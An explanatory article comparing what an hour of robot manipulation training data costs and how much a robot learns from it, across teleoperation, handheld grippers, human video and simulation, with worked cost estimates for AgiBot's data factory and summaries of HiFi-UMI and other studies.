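# What a useful hour of robot training data costs: teleoperation, handheld capture, human video and simulation compared

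## What a useful hour of robot data is

Robots that handle objects now learn largely by imitation. Cameras and sensors record a person doing a task, and engineers train a neural network to reproduce the recorded movement in similar scenes. Such recordings are scarce. Some laboratories and companies pay people to drive robots by remote control, some have people work with a camera on their head, and some generate the movement in a simulator without a person performing it. Sellers and researchers usually count the result in hours, but what an hour costs to make and how much a robot learns from it depend on the method.

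### Learning from a recording

*How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes the basic step of behavioural cloning. The network receives the camera images and the robot's state at one moment in the recording and predicts the robot's next actions. Training software compares the prediction with what the demonstrator made the robot do, then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the difference.

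Each training example therefore has an input and a correct answer. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), the input is an observation o_t and a language instruction l_t, and the answer is the chunk of actions from time t to t+H. For the paper's two-armed mobile robot, each step of the chunk is a list of 16 numbers: six for the position and orientation of each arm's end, one for each gripper, and two for the moving base. A network trained this way is a vision-language-action model. A world-action model also predicts the coming video frames, so it can learn something from footage without robot commands.

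Text needs no such preparation, because the next word in any passage serves as the correct answer. Potter cites an estimate that the internet holds about 300 trillion tokens (word fragments) of usable quality. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025) estimates that a person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read or view the training data for a large vision-language model, whereas robot training needs video paired with motor commands, which hardly anyone had reason to record. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) merged robot recordings from six families of datasets, including simulated ones, and got 10,207 hours, or about 14 months. YouTube has far more footage of people using their hands, but it doesn't record their movements directly, so software has to work out the motion from the pixels.

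Training usually runs in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns from a large mixed collection of data that may span many robots, tasks and places. In post-training, which many papers call fine-tuning, engineers adapt the network to one robot and the tasks they want done. Post-training uses much less data. *UniDex* (2026) pretrains a model for robot hands on data derived from human video, then post-trains it on only 50 robot demonstrations per task. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that several systems support a three-stage recipe: a large amount of head-camera video, then tens of hours of matched human and robot recordings, then a little teleoperation on the target robot.

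### Four sources

In teleoperation, a person drives a real robot through a task while the system records its cameras, joint positions and commands. The robot has therefore executed every recorded action itself, with real friction and objects. But each hour requires a robot, a control rig, a trained operator and a staged scene, and *HumanScale* (2026) puts even the low-cost ALOHA station at about 20,000 dollars. Operators often cannot feel what the robot touches, which makes their movements clumsy.

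The next two methods capture data without a robot. In the first, a person works with a handheld gripper of the UMI (Universal Manipulation Interface) type, which is shaped like the robot's gripper and carries a camera and position tracking. This records the gripper's path through real kitchens and shops, but not the joint positions of a robot arm, so engineers must still work out how an arm can follow the path. The second method, egocentric video, uses a camera on the head or body to record people using their own hands in ordinary surroundings. The video contains no robot actions, so software has to reconstruct the hand movements and translate them for the robot.

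Simulation generates robot movement inside a physics engine, with executable actions and exact labels for every contact and position. What it lacks is the real physics of touch. Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimetre can separate carrying a glass of water from dropping it. (Ye and colleagues stack these sources in a pyramid, one of several published attempts at ranking them.)

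The embodiment gap is the difference in body, sensors and movement between whoever made the data and the robot that learns from it. In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured which parts of a movement models can learn from human video despite this gap. They held the robot data fixed and increased the human video from about 18 hours to about 1,850. The models' error in predicting a real robot's wrist positions fell by about a fifth, but their error on wrist rotation and fingertips showed no consistent decline. Human video, at least as these models used it, was useful for learning where to put the hand but much less so for learning what the fingers should do there.

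### Pay, cost and price

A figure in yuan or dollars "per hour of robot data" can mean three things. The collector's pay is what a worker earns. The producer's cost adds equipment, premises, annotation, inspection and working time that produced nothing. The buyer's price is what a customer pays for the finished data, which may not cover the producer's cost.

Many of the available figures come from China. All conversions from yuan use 6.705 to the dollar, the official central parity rate for 4 December 2026 given in Yicai Global's *Chinese Yuan Strengthens Against US Dollar to Hit 4.5-Year High* (2026).

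*What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* (2026), from the newsletter Inside China's Machine, compares pay, price and production cost for teleoperation. Collectors earn 21 to 26 yuan (3.10 to 3.90 dollars) per hour of their shift, and buyers pay 500 to 1,000 yuan (75 to 149 dollars) per hour of data. The newsletter estimates that labour and the robot alone cost the producer about 740 to 890 yuan (110 to 133 dollars) per usable hour at a busy station, so a producer selling at the lower end of the price range loses money before paying for premises or inspection. The estimate is rough, relying on press reports of site visits and an assumed three-year life for the robot, but it is still a better guide to the business than the wage.

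The labels are easy to confuse. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* gives the same 500 to 1,000 yuan as a cost, without specifying whose cost it is.

### From paid hours to useful hours

Pay and cost per hour differ so much mainly because they count different hours. A paid hour is an hour of a collector's working time, whether or not it produces usable data. A usable hour is an hour of recording that passes quality checks and can be used for training. Yield is usable hours divided by paid hours.

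Much of a paid hour goes to putting objects back, restarting failed attempts and waiting. In the experiments for *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), teleoperation took two people and produced about 14 minutes of demonstration per person-hour, while one person filming their own hands produced about 45 minutes. These are yields of 0.23 and 0.75 before any further quality check. At a commercial data factory, the yield can also fall far below the rate the operator advertises.

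More data can be discarded after recording. Yuan and colleagues kept a tenth of about 18,000 hours of raw video because they needed complete actions, steady camera tracking and visible hands. Keeping the rest would not necessarily have helped. *SiMDex* (2026) reports that doubling a teleoperation set of about 12.4 hours by adding early, lower-quality recordings did not improve the baseline policy.

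Who bears this loss depends on the contract. Workers who film themselves for online platforms are typically paid per accepted hour, so when an hour is rejected, the worker goes unpaid for it and the platform loses almost nothing. The rate per accepted hour already accounts for yield, so dividing it by yield would count the loss twice.

Even a usable hour of video may teach a particular robot much less than a usable hour of that robot's own teleoperation. The transfer rate expresses the difference: it is the number of usable teleoperation hours that one usable hour from another source replaces, for a stated robot, task and training stage. A useful hour is a usable hour weighted by its transfer rate, so that one usable hour of teleoperation counts as one. The cost of a useful hour is then:

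**cost per useful hour = ((labour + equipment per paid hour) / yield + processing per usable hour) / transfer rate**

In a hypothetical case, a company spends 20 dollars on labour and equipment for each paid hour of head-camera video. Half of that video is usable, so a usable hour costs 40 dollars to record. Reconstructing the hand movements and labelling them adds another 40 dollars, bringing the total to 80. If four such hours are as useful for training as one hour of teleoperation, the transfer rate is 0.25, and a useful hour costs 320 dollars.

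The 20-dollar hour ends up costing 320 dollars, so teleoperation at 300 dollars per usable hour would be cheaper. Halving the company's labour and equipment bill would lower the cost to 240 dollars, while doubling the transfer rate would lower it to 160. A buyer of finished data can calculate the cost by adding any remaining processing costs to the price per usable hour, then dividing the total by the transfer rate.

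### Why the transfer rate moves

The formula's weak point is its last term, the transfer rate. Wages and yields can be looked up or timed, but measuring a transfer rate requires training robots on different data mixtures and comparing the results. The rate then holds only for the conditions of that comparison.

*UniDex* reports one of the few explicit measurements of how many human demonstrations it takes to replace a robot demonstration. When fine-tuning on a coffee-making task, about two human demonstrations could replace one robot demonstration. The human demonstrations were also about 5.2 times faster to collect, so an hour spent collecting them was worth about 2.6 hours spent collecting robot demonstrations. Human data can therefore be less useful per demonstration but more useful per hour, and published results often give only the per-demonstration ratio.

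In the same experiment, success stayed near zero without robot data, however many human demonstrations were used. *DexRoam* (2026) reports the same pattern. Adding 50 human demonstrations per task made 25 robot demonstrations as effective as 50, but the robot never succeeded without any robot demonstrations. The paper concludes that human data "amplifies rather than replaces robot data". A rate of 0.5 measured alongside robot data therefore can't be used to predict results without it.

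Nor does the rate stay put as the human data grow. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hand2Robot*, post-trained a robot hand on three tasks with different mixtures:

| Robot demonstrations per task | Human demonstrations per task | Mean success |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 48.3% |
| 40 | 0 | 60.0% |
| 60 | 0 | 81.7% |
| 20 | 50 | 55.0% |
| 20 | 100 | 80.0% |
| 0 | 100 | 8.3% |

By linear interpolation between the robot-only results, the 50 human demonstrations replaced about 11 robot ones, a rate of 0.23, and the 100 replaced about 38, a rate of 0.38. These rates are rough because each success figure rests on only 60 trials, and the gain from the first 50 could be chance. The software had a larger effect. When the team processed the same 100 videos with a generic hand tracker and basic retargeting, success dropped to 18.3%, below the 48.3% from robot data alone. The transfer rate was negative,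 so videos processed this way would not be worth adding even if they were free.

An hour of human video can also be worth more than an hour of teleoperation. *HumanEgo* (2026) varied the mix of the two within a fixed total of 30 minutes of recording. Teleoperation alone gave 65% success, and human video alone gave 95%. Training on human video alone failed in the other studies. The difference may be that HumanEgo's method represents human and robot movement in a form meant to give the network similar inputs from both. Much of the data's apparent value probably comes from how well the method translates between human and robot movement.

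How useful the data is also depends on the task. *EgoHumanoid-V2* (2026) compared 200 human demonstrations with 50 robot demonstrations on a humanoid. The human data came within about three percentage points of the robot data for pulling a curtain, but fell ten points short for closing a laptop.

The usefulness of an hour of data also depends on the training stage and on what the network learned earlier. Kareer and colleagues added a few hours of human video at post-training, showing homes, objects or rules that the robot data did not cover. Success at tidying a spice rack in an unseen kitchen rose from 32% to 71%, but the gain appeared only in models whose pretraining had already covered a wide range of robots, tasks and scenes. Adding video at the pretraining stage helped less in *EgoStudy*, where the hundredfold increase raised success after post-training by about six percentage points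 on a simulated benchmark.

The idea of counting one kind of data in units of another has a precedent in language models. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, asked how much extra Python code a model would have needed to do as well as one pretrained on ordinary text. They called the answer the effective data transferred, D_T, and while code was scarce it followed a simple law:

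D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

Here D_F is the amount of code used for fine-tuning, N is the size of the model, and k, α and β are constants fitted to the results. For text to Python, α was 0.18. With ten times as much fine-tuning code, pretraining therefore replaced about 1.5 times as much code as before, but its contribution relative to the fine-tuning code shrank by a factor of 6.6. Once code was plentiful, small pretrained models did worse than models trained from scratch. Nobody has shown that the same law holds for robots, but *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (2025) suggests a similar pattern for simulated data, which was most effective when real demonstrations were few or moderate in number. With 50 real demonstrations, a robot that did poorly on real data alone succeeded in 19 of 20 trials after simulated data was added. By 150, the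 task was past the range where simulation was most effective.

Whatever the source, an hour of data is worth more when it adds new environments or objects than when it repeats old ones. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) found that new environments and objects improved a robot more than further demonstrations with the old ones. Yuan and colleagues compared video from a single dataset with a similar volume from several. Wrist errors were 2.8 to 5.7 times as large with the single dataset, although the robot supervision also differed between the two conditions.

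### Costs that come once

The formula covers costs that recur with every hour. It includes the robot, because a robot wears out and a producer can spread its price over the hours it works. It excludes the one-time costs of building a simulator, modelling its scenes and writing the software that turns video into robot actions. Their cost per hour depends on how many hours of data the producer makes.

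*Real2Sem2Real* (2026) turns one human video into simulated robot episodes. Set-up takes about a minute of human work and 25 minutes on a GPU, after which each episode takes 3.6 seconds. Teleoperation takes about 48 seconds per demonstration from the start. Including set-up, each simulated episode takes an average of about 160 seconds if only ten are made, more than three times as long as teleoperation, but 4.4 seconds if 2,000 are made. The two methods break even at about 35 episodes, though a laboratory that had to build the system first would need many more.

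## Teleoperation: what an hour costs at AgiBot's data factory

Teleoperation has little of this set-up cost, but as *HumanScale* notes, its output grows only in proportion to the robot fleet and the budget. The best-documented large operation is the data factory of AgiBot, a Shanghai maker of humanoid robots. The factory began collecting data in September 2024. Reporters have visited it several times, and AgiBot has released about a million of its recordings.

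*AgiBot World Colosseo* (Bu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a 4,000-square-metre factory with mock homes, shops, restaurants, offices and industrial workstations. An operator wears a virtual-reality headset and moves handheld controllers, and software converts those movements into joint angles for the robot's arms. The robot records its joint positions and camera images 30 times a second. Annotators then check each recording against a written standard for the task and label its steps. The team also cuts out idle frames, a step it added after a robot trained on the data paused too long before moving.

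Operators spend part of their day keeping the data varied and up to standard. Huanqiu's *5年后,花5万就能买个人形机器人做家务?* describes AgiBot operators moving the cup and the teapot between pours, because identical repetitions add little to training. At a training ground in Qingdao, a take that runs over its set time does not count, according to Qingdao Evening News (2026).

### From clips to yuan

Factories report their output in clips, but buyers pay by the hour. The July 2026 estimate in *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* converts clips to hours using the totals for the public dataset AgiBot World, which has 1,001,552 trajectories (recorded movements) lasting 2,976.4 hours. Bu and colleagues give the same totals. The average trajectory therefore lasts 10.7 seconds, and an hour of data contains about 336 of them.

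Yao Maoqing, an AgiBot executive, told reporters that each robot has at least one operator and that some tasks need a second person to reset the scene. The newsletter counts one operator per robot, who works 7.5 to 9.5 hours a day for 21 to 26 yuan an hour.

A robot's daily output can be estimated in two ways. In June 2025 a reporter watched a mock drinks shop where one station recorded about 200 clips a day. At 10.7 seconds each, that is 36 minutes of data. Yao told the same reporter that the whole factory had recorded over a million clips since September 2024. A million clips over about nine months and 100 robots is 37 clips, or 6.6 minutes of data, per robot per day.

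The newsletter estimates the robot's cost from the price of a competitor's machine. Leju, another Chinese manufacturer, sold 577 Kuavo humanoids in 2025 at an average of 308,100 yuan (about 46,000 dollars), according to its IPO prospectus. (TMTPost's *Tencent-backed Leju Robot Files for an IPO in Shenzhen* gives the same number of sales, up from 32 the year before.) Spread over three years, that price comes to 281 yuan (42 dollars) a day, including days when the robot isn't used.

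| | One busy station | Whole factory |
|---|---|---|
| Usable minutes per robot per day | 36 | 6.6 |
| Robot-days per usable hour | 1.7 | 9.1 |
| Labour per usable hour | 265–416 yuan ($40–62) | 1,431–2,244 yuan ($213–335) |
| Robot per usable hour | 473 yuan ($71) | 2,555 yuan ($381) |
| Total per usable hour | about 740–890 yuan ($110–133) | about 3,990–4,800 yuan ($595–716) |

A robot and its operator cost 439 to 528 yuan (65 to 79 dollars) a day in both columns. The cost per useful hour differs only because of the yield, which is 6 to 8 percent of paid time at the station and 1 to 1.5 percent across the factory.

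*一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026) reports the same selling price as the newsletter, 500 to 1,000 yuan (75 to 149 dollars) an hour, based on the business site Huxiu's own enquiries. At the station rate, data sold at the bottom of that range makes a loss. At the factory rate, labour and the robot cost at least four times the top price. To cover these two items alone, a robot must produce 26 to 32 usable minutes of data a day if the data sells at 1,000 yuan an hour, or 53 to 63 minutes if it sells at 500.

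The customer also has to accept those minutes. 易 distinguishes between hours recorded, hours that pass the producer's checks and hours the customer accepts. If the customer rejects a batch, the producer has still paid to make it.

### How long a clip lasts

Two hundred clips a day at one station looks reasonable. An AgiBot operator told Huanqiu that a sweeping task yields several hundred clips a day, and Huanqiu (2026) describes another operator and robot making oatmeal about 300 times a day. The clip length of 10.7 seconds is more doubtful.

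Bu and colleagues also write that their trajectories typically last about 30 seconds, and that most last between 30 and 60. This cannot be true of the same million trajectories, because even half of them, at 30 seconds each, would total nearly 4,200 hours, more than the whole dataset. GT-111's *agibotworld-v3-ee*, a conversion of part of AgiBot World into another format, contains 33,609 episodes and 56.9 million frames. At 30 frames a second, its episodes average 56 seconds. Perhaps the million trajectories are short segments, several of which make up one complete performance of a task.

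A reporter at a station would more likely count complete performances of a task. In AgiBot's mock kitchen, Huanqiu counts one clip only after the robot has taken a jar from the rack, opened it, spooned seasoning into the pan, closed the jar and put it back. That whole sequence would be hard to do by remote control in 10.7 seconds.

If the drinks-shop clips lasted 30 seconds each, the station produced 100 minutes of data a day, and a usable hour cost 263 to 317 yuan (39 to 47 dollars) in labour and equipment. At that clip length, the yield was about 0.2, close to the 0.23 from the laboratory teleoperation described earlier.

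It would also fit a rival estimate. *具身智能训练场研究报告* (2026), by the Chinese state research institute CAICT, puts a usable hour of teleoperation at about 275 yuan (41 dollars) for a large operation, including equipment, labour and the scene, and at several thousand yuan for a small one. CAICT takes these numbers from the data company IT Juzi without showing the calculation, so the agreement could be a coincidence. Still, 740 to 890 yuan is probably too high for a station working all day.

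The factory rate does not have this problem. AgiBot World contains 2,976 hours however one divides it into clips.

### How much the factory records

The factory rate has a different weakness. It is calculated as if the million clips were everything the robots recorded in nine months, but AgiBot released the million-trajectory dataset on 1 March 2025, about six months after collection began. Unless the factory then stopped work, the "over a million" that Yao mentioned in June was well short of the true total.

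Other reports give very different output figures for roughly the same 100 robots. KrASIA's *Inside Agibot's Shanghai center, robots learn to master tasks in human-like ways* reports over a million "data points" in the first two months, and 30,000 to 50,000 a day. The newsletter cites a figure of just over a thousand clips a day from a visit in February 2025. The table applies the newsletter's clip length and daily cost to each figure, and adds the Qingdao training ground as an outside check.

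| Reported output | Usable minutes per robot per day | Labour and robot per usable hour |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, 30,000–50,000 a day | 53–89 | 300–590 yuan ($44–88) |
| AgiBot, 200 a day at one station | 36 | 740–890 yuan ($110–133) |
| AgiBot, a million in two months | 30 | 890–1,070 yuan ($132–159) |
| Qingdao, a million a year from 31 robots | 16 | 1,670–2,010 yuan ($249–300) |
| AgiBot, a million in six months | 10 | 2,670–3,210 yuan ($398–479) |
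| AgiBot, a million in nine months | 6.6 | 3,990–4,800 yuan ($595–716) |
| AgiBot, a thousand a day | 1.8 | 14,800–17,800 yuan ($2,200–2,650) |

The top row probably includes simulated data, since Huanqiu describes the factory's daily output as tens of thousands of real and simulated items together. The Qingdao figure is what the manager says the site can produce, and actual output may be lower. The comparison is still useful because the site's main robot is Leju's Kuavo, whose price the newsletter used.

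Robot data collection has had very low output before. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* cites an earlier DeepMind project in which 13 robots took 17 months to record about 130,000 trajectories. That is roughly 19 per robot per day, half of AgiBot's nine-month average.

Counting six months instead of nine lowers the estimated cost per usable hour, but the factory's long working day raises it. Gulf Today's *China's humanoid robots aim to transform manufacturing* (2025) reports that 200 people operate about 100 robots there every day, and The Japan Times reports that the site runs for 17 hours a day. These figures suggest two shifts, with one operator per robot on each. The newsletter's estimate includes pay for only one shift. With six months and two shifts, the total is about 3,600 to 4,700 yuan (540 to 700 dollars) per usable hour, close to the estimate before either adjustment.

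The effect of a second shift at the single station depends on whether the reporter's 200 clips a day came from one shift or two. If they came from one, adding a second would halve the robot's cost per clip, and the total would fall to about 500 to 650 yuan (75 to 97 dollars). If they came from two, the labour cost would double and the total would rise to about 1,000 to 1,300 yuan (149 to 194 dollars).

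How much data AgiBot recorded but did not release is unknown. The average cost would fall to 1,000 yuan only if the factory had produced roughly four times as much usable data by March 2025 as it released. A company that trains its own models might well hold back that much, but no public evidence shows that AgiBot did.

Yao now runs a data company that AgiBot spun off, and Huanqiu reports that he plans to collect two to three million hours on real robots in 2026. At 36 minutes per robot per day, even two million hours would need more than 9,000 robots working every day of the year. The plan therefore needs a huge fleet or a much higher yield than the drinks-shop station appears to have had.

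### The robot's price and the missing overheads

The other assumptions matter less. If a robot lasts five years instead of three, the total falls by roughly a quarter, to about 550 to 700 yuan (82 to 104 dollars) at the station rate and 2,960 to 3,780 yuan (441 to 564 dollars) at the factory rate. Five years may be optimistic, because operators use the robot all day and data from an old model may not suit the next one.

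Leju's price may also overstate AgiBot's robot costs, because AgiBot builds its own. In The Star's *Tech start-up in China eyes cheaper robots, new applications* (2025), co-founder Peng Zhihui says AgiBot's robots will cost under 200,000 yuan (30,000 dollars) at scale. With that price spread over three years, the station total would be about 570 to 720 yuan (85 to 107 dollars).

However, including the omitted overheads would raise the estimate. It leaves out premises, annotation, inspection and the costs of employing the operator beyond their pay. Gulf Today reports that AgiBot got its building rent-free with help from the Shanghai authorities, but a competitor might have to pay for one.

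Support staff could cost as much as the operators. Chen Yishi, who runs the robotics company Joyful Embodied, told China Daily (2026) that each robot in continuous operation creates about three technical jobs in annotation, algorithms and maintenance. A robot working around the clock needs about three operators, so that is about one technician per operator. At operators' wages, the technicians would add another 265 to 416 yuan (40 to 62 dollars) to the cost of each usable hour at the station. Chen was promoting a new facility and had reason to overstate the number of jobs, but some of this work is unavoidable. When Bu and colleagues trained a model on 528 checked recordings of wiping a table, it scored 0.18 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than one trained on 482 unchecked recordings.

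The cost estimate depends most on the assumed number of usable minutes per robot per day. Using the factory rate instead of the station rate multiplies the cost by more than five, far more than any plausible change to the robot's price or lifespan would. A buyer who wants to know whether a supplier can survive at 500 yuan an hour should ask for its accepted hours and robot-days over a whole year, since one good day at one station isn't enough evidence.

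Public money may be holding the price down. CAICT counted more than 70 Chinese training grounds operating by the end of June 2026 and 46 more being built or planned, many with local government support. It warns that their real output is limited and that they have not yet found a sustainable business model. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* concludes that the profit lies in selling robots to such sites. These sales accounted for about 45 percent of Leju's revenue from the Kuavo line. But Leju is losing money too, and TMTPost reports that it will not make a profit before 2028.

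### What the hours did for a robot

Bu and colleagues compared AgiBot's recordings with data from elsewhere by pretraining the same model on either AgiBot World or Open X-Embodiment, a collection pooled from many laboratories and kinds of robot. On three real tasks, the model pretrained on AgiBot World scored 0.77 in familiar settings and 0.67 in altered ones, while the model pretrained on Open X-Embodiment scored 0.47 and 0.38. Even pretraining on an early 236-hour release of AgiBot World gave better results than pretraining on about 2,000 hours of the pooled data.

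So the usefulness of an hour of teleoperation varies too. The test favoured AgiBot because the tasks came from its own collection, and part of the gain must come from data that matched the test. A buyer of teleoperation is also paying for that match, so someone with a different robot should expect less from the same hour.

The team also reports that performance followed a power law as the dataset grew from 9,200 trajectories to a million, with a correlation of 0.97. The fit uses only three dataset sizes, so it is weak evidence of how much another thousand hours of data would improve performance.

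### The same hour in the United States

American operators cost far more, although good figures are hard to find. Robotics Center, which sells data-collection services, puts base pay in mid-cost cities at 20 to 35 dollars an hour, and the full cost of employing someone with base pay of 28 dollars at 36 to 40 dollars an hour. Yao told KrASIA that American labour costs ten times as much as Chinese labour, which would mean 31 to 39 dollars an hour. Both sources' figures are only rough guides, because Robotics Center has an interest in making in-house collection look expensive and Yao was making a case for Chinese robotics.

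This estimate uses the $20,000 ALOHA station as the equipment, although it is a much simpler machine than a humanoid. Spread over three years, the station costs $18 a day, while an operator at $36 to $40 an hour costs $270 to $300 for a 7.5-hour shift. A usable hour therefore costs about $485 to $535 before overheads if each day yields 36 usable minutes, or about $175 to $190 if it yields 100. Both ranges are roughly four times the Chinese figures for the same output.

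The robot accounts for more than half of the cost in the Chinese estimate, but only about 6 percent in the American one. Cheaper robots would therefore save a Chinese producer a lot but hardly help an American one. To cut costs substantially, an American producer has to get more usable minutes from each shift or find a method that needs less labour.

Universities and research institutes collected much of the teleoperation data before the factories opened. Their best-known dataset is DROID, which Stanford, Berkeley, the Toyota Research Institute and other institutions recorded in North America, Asia and Europe with one model of robot arm. According to CAICT, 50 people took 12 months to collect 76,000 recordings, or about 350 hours. That is about seven hours of data per person, but the cost of each hour can't be calculated without knowing how many hours they worked.

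AgiBot collected more than eight times as many hours of data as DROID in about half the time. But DROID's data covers 564 scenes, according to *HumanScale*, with an average of about 37 minutes in each. AgiBot's 2,976 hours come from 106 scenes, an average of 28 hours in each. Data from new scenes tends to improve a robot more than additional data from the same scenes, so AgiBot's advantage in training is probably smaller than its advantage in hours.

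## Handheld grippers: HiFi-UMI and capture without a robot

AgiBot's recordings come from few places because its robots stay in the factory. A handheld gripper weighs under a kilogram, so a collector can record in a kitchen in the morning and a shop in the afternoon. But no robot takes part, so some embodiment gap remains.

### From camera footage to robot movement

*Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design that a growing number of devices build on. The collector squeezes a trigger to close two soft 3D-printed fingers, and a wide-angle GoPro camera mounted behind them is the only recording device. In each new room, the collector first spends about a minute moving the gripper slowly around, and software builds a map of the room from that footage. The software then matches each frame of a demonstration to the map to work out where the camera was.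 Data from the GoPro's motion sensor fills in when the picture blurs. It also sets the scale, because a small movement close up looks the same through a single camera as a large one further away. The recovered positions differed from a motion-capture system's by 6.1 mm on average. The software reads the gripper's opening from printed markers on the fingers.

A robot arm then has to follow that path from a base that stands somewhere else. Chi and colleagues therefore describe each future position relative to where the gripper is now:

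ΔT = T(t₀)⁻¹ × T(t₀ + δ)

Here T(t) is the gripper's position and orientation at time t, and δ is how far ahead the model predicts. A relative movement such as "ten centimetres forward, tilted left" means the same thing for any arm in any room. When placing a cup on a saucer with the handle to the left, the robot succeeded in all 20 trials with relative positions, but only 5 of 20 with positions measured from the robot's base.

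The robot has the same fingers and the same camera in the same place, so its view of the task is almost identical to the view in the training data. Most of the remaining embodiment gap is in the arm. The cup model also worked in 18 of 20 trials on another make of arm.

### What the recording leaves out

Both failures on the second arm happened because a joint reached its limit. A person can reach around a tap in ways that a given robot can't, and the recording doesn't show this. Producers can check each path against a model of the arm and discard the ones it can't follow. To do this, they need to know which robot will use the data, because a recording that suits one arm may be useless for another.

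The recordings also contain no robot delay. A real robot's camera, computer and motors lag slightly, so Chi and colleagues measured the lags and sent commands early to compensate. Without this correction, the success rate for tossing objects into bins fell from 87.5% to 57.5%.

The soft fingers deform as they squeeze, so the gripper's opening gives some indication of grip force, but the original device has no sensor to measure how hard the collector presses a sponge against a plate.

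Handheld data also contains few examples of how to recover from the robot's own mistakes, because a person rarely fumbles an object the way a half-trained robot does. Collectors can stage recoveries, but only for problems they have thought of. For a dishwashing task, Chi and colleagues had a demonstrator record what to do when someone added more ketchup to a plate.

### Fifty demonstrations, then another room

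The portability of handheld grippers was useful from the start. Three people working a total of 12 hours recorded 1,400 cup demonstrations in 30 homes, offices, restaurants and outdoor places. A model trained on these demonstrations succeeded in 43 of 60 trials at two new locations, while a model trained on 305 demonstrations from one laboratory failed all 20 of its trials there.

That comparison changed both the number of places and the number of demonstrations. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* varied them separately, using the same kind of gripper and more than 15,000 robot trials. It paired each place with a different object, and performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per place (400 in total for 8 places, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32). Adding places kept helping even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same.

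The team then applied this recipe to two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four collectors spent one afternoon recording 50 demonstrations of each task in each of 32 places. The robot then succeeded 87.5% of the time with towels and 90% with chargers, in eight places and with objects that were not in the training data. If the afternoon lasted five hours, collecting the data for these two fairly reliable skills took 20 person-hours.

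Going beyond 90% would require data from many more places. For arranging a computer mouse on its pad, the fitted curve predicts that raising the score from 0.93 to 0.99 would require collecting data in 1,191 places instead of 32. Nobody has checked that prediction, and each model in the study did only one task.

Collecting in new places also lowers the yield. When the collectors stayed in one room, 98% or more of their demonstrations passed the tracking check. Across 32 rooms with the same object, 87 to 89% passed, because the software loses track of the camera's position near blank walls and in dark corners. The team avoided drawers because a large moving surface can make the software wrongly register the camera as still.

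### HiFi-UMI against teleoperation

Developers have mostly used handheld recordings for pretraining and teleoperation for post-training. *HiFi-UMI* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more accurate handheld recordings could replace teleoperation in post-training.

A HiFi-UMI collector wears two cameras on the head and a glove-like gripper on each hand. The head cameras track their own path through the room and a cube of markers on each gripper. Each gripper also has two wide-angle cameras. One electrical signal triggers all six cameras, the motion sensors and the sensors that measure the grippers' opening, which keeps timing differences below 40 microseconds. In the original two-handed set-up, the cameras could be out of sync by a sixtieth of a second. A hand moving at one metre per second travels 17 mm in that time, but only 0.04 mm in 40 microseconds. HiFi-UMI's reported position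 error is 3 mm.

Software then replays every recording on a simulated robot and rejects those the robot couldn't perform. About 96% of recordings pass both the tracking and replay checks. The team has collected more than 20,000 hours and released 2,000 of them.

For the comparison, the team post-trained two versions of each of three models, one on handheld demonstrations and the other on teleoperated ones. The four tasks were wiping a stain, folding a shirt, inserting a remote control into a box, and sorting fruit and vegetables. The team tested each version 40 times per task, for a total of 640 trials with the two vision-language-action models and 320 with the world-action model.

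| Model | Handheld | Teleoperation | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarVLA-QwenPI (vision-language-action) | 51.3% | 53.8% | −2.5 |
| OpenPI-π0.5 (vision-language-action) | 77.5% | 74.4% | +3.1 |
| LingBot-VA (world-action) | 56.9% | 57.5% | −0.6 |

In total, each source produced 297 successes in 480 trials. Because of chance, the true success rates could still differ by about six percentage points in either direction, or about ten for any single model.

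The result is most striking for StarVLA-QwenPI, whose action-producing part was trained from scratch. In *UniDex* and *DexRoam*, robots that learned a task from human demonstrations alone almost never succeeded. Here the robot had the same gripper and wrist cameras as the collector, which probably explains much of the difference. Greater accuracy may also have helped, but the team didn't test a less accurate version of the device, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the 3 mm tracking and the shared trigger were necessary.

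Models trained on handheld data may still recover less well when something goes wrong. Wei and colleagues saw the handheld-trained LingBot-VA reach decisively for the remote control but often need several attempts when its first grasp was poor. It succeeded in 42.5% of those trials, against 50% when trained on teleoperation data. That is a difference of only three trials, and OpenPI-π0.5 showed the opposite pattern. To improve recovery, *HIL-UMI* (2026) proposes running the current model during collection to detect situations unlike those in its training data, then using them to guide which demonstrations people record. HiFi-UMI's live warnings cover only recording faults, such as blur or a hand leaving the picture.

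### What near-parity implies

The team used far more handheld data than teleoperated data to reach equal success, so an hour of handheld data wasn't necessarily worth an hour of teleoperation. Each task had 3,200 handheld demonstrations, totaling 10 to 20 hours, and about 300 teleoperated ones, totaling 3 to 7 hours. If the longest tasks were the same in both sets, the transfer rate is about 0.3 to 0.35 hours of teleoperation per handheld hour.

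The ratio is worse when counted by demonstration, at almost 11 handheld demonstrations for each teleoperated one. It looks better by the hour because teleoperation is slow. A handheld demonstration lasted roughly 11 to 23 seconds, and a teleoperated one lasted 36 to 84 seconds.

The true rate could be higher. OpenPI-π0.5 inserted the remote control in 70% of trials after 1,600 handheld demonstrations and 85% after 3,200, compared with 77.5% after teleoperation. By interpolation, about 2,400 handheld demonstrations would have matched teleoperation, which would put the rate for that task slightly above 0.4. The test also favoured teleoperation, because its demonstrations came from the test room and none of the handheld ones did. In a new room, the teleoperated data would probably lose more of its value than the handheld data. The rate could also be lower, because the team didn't test smaller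 teleoperation sets. If 150 teleoperated demonstrations would have worked as well as 300, the handheld rate would be half as high.

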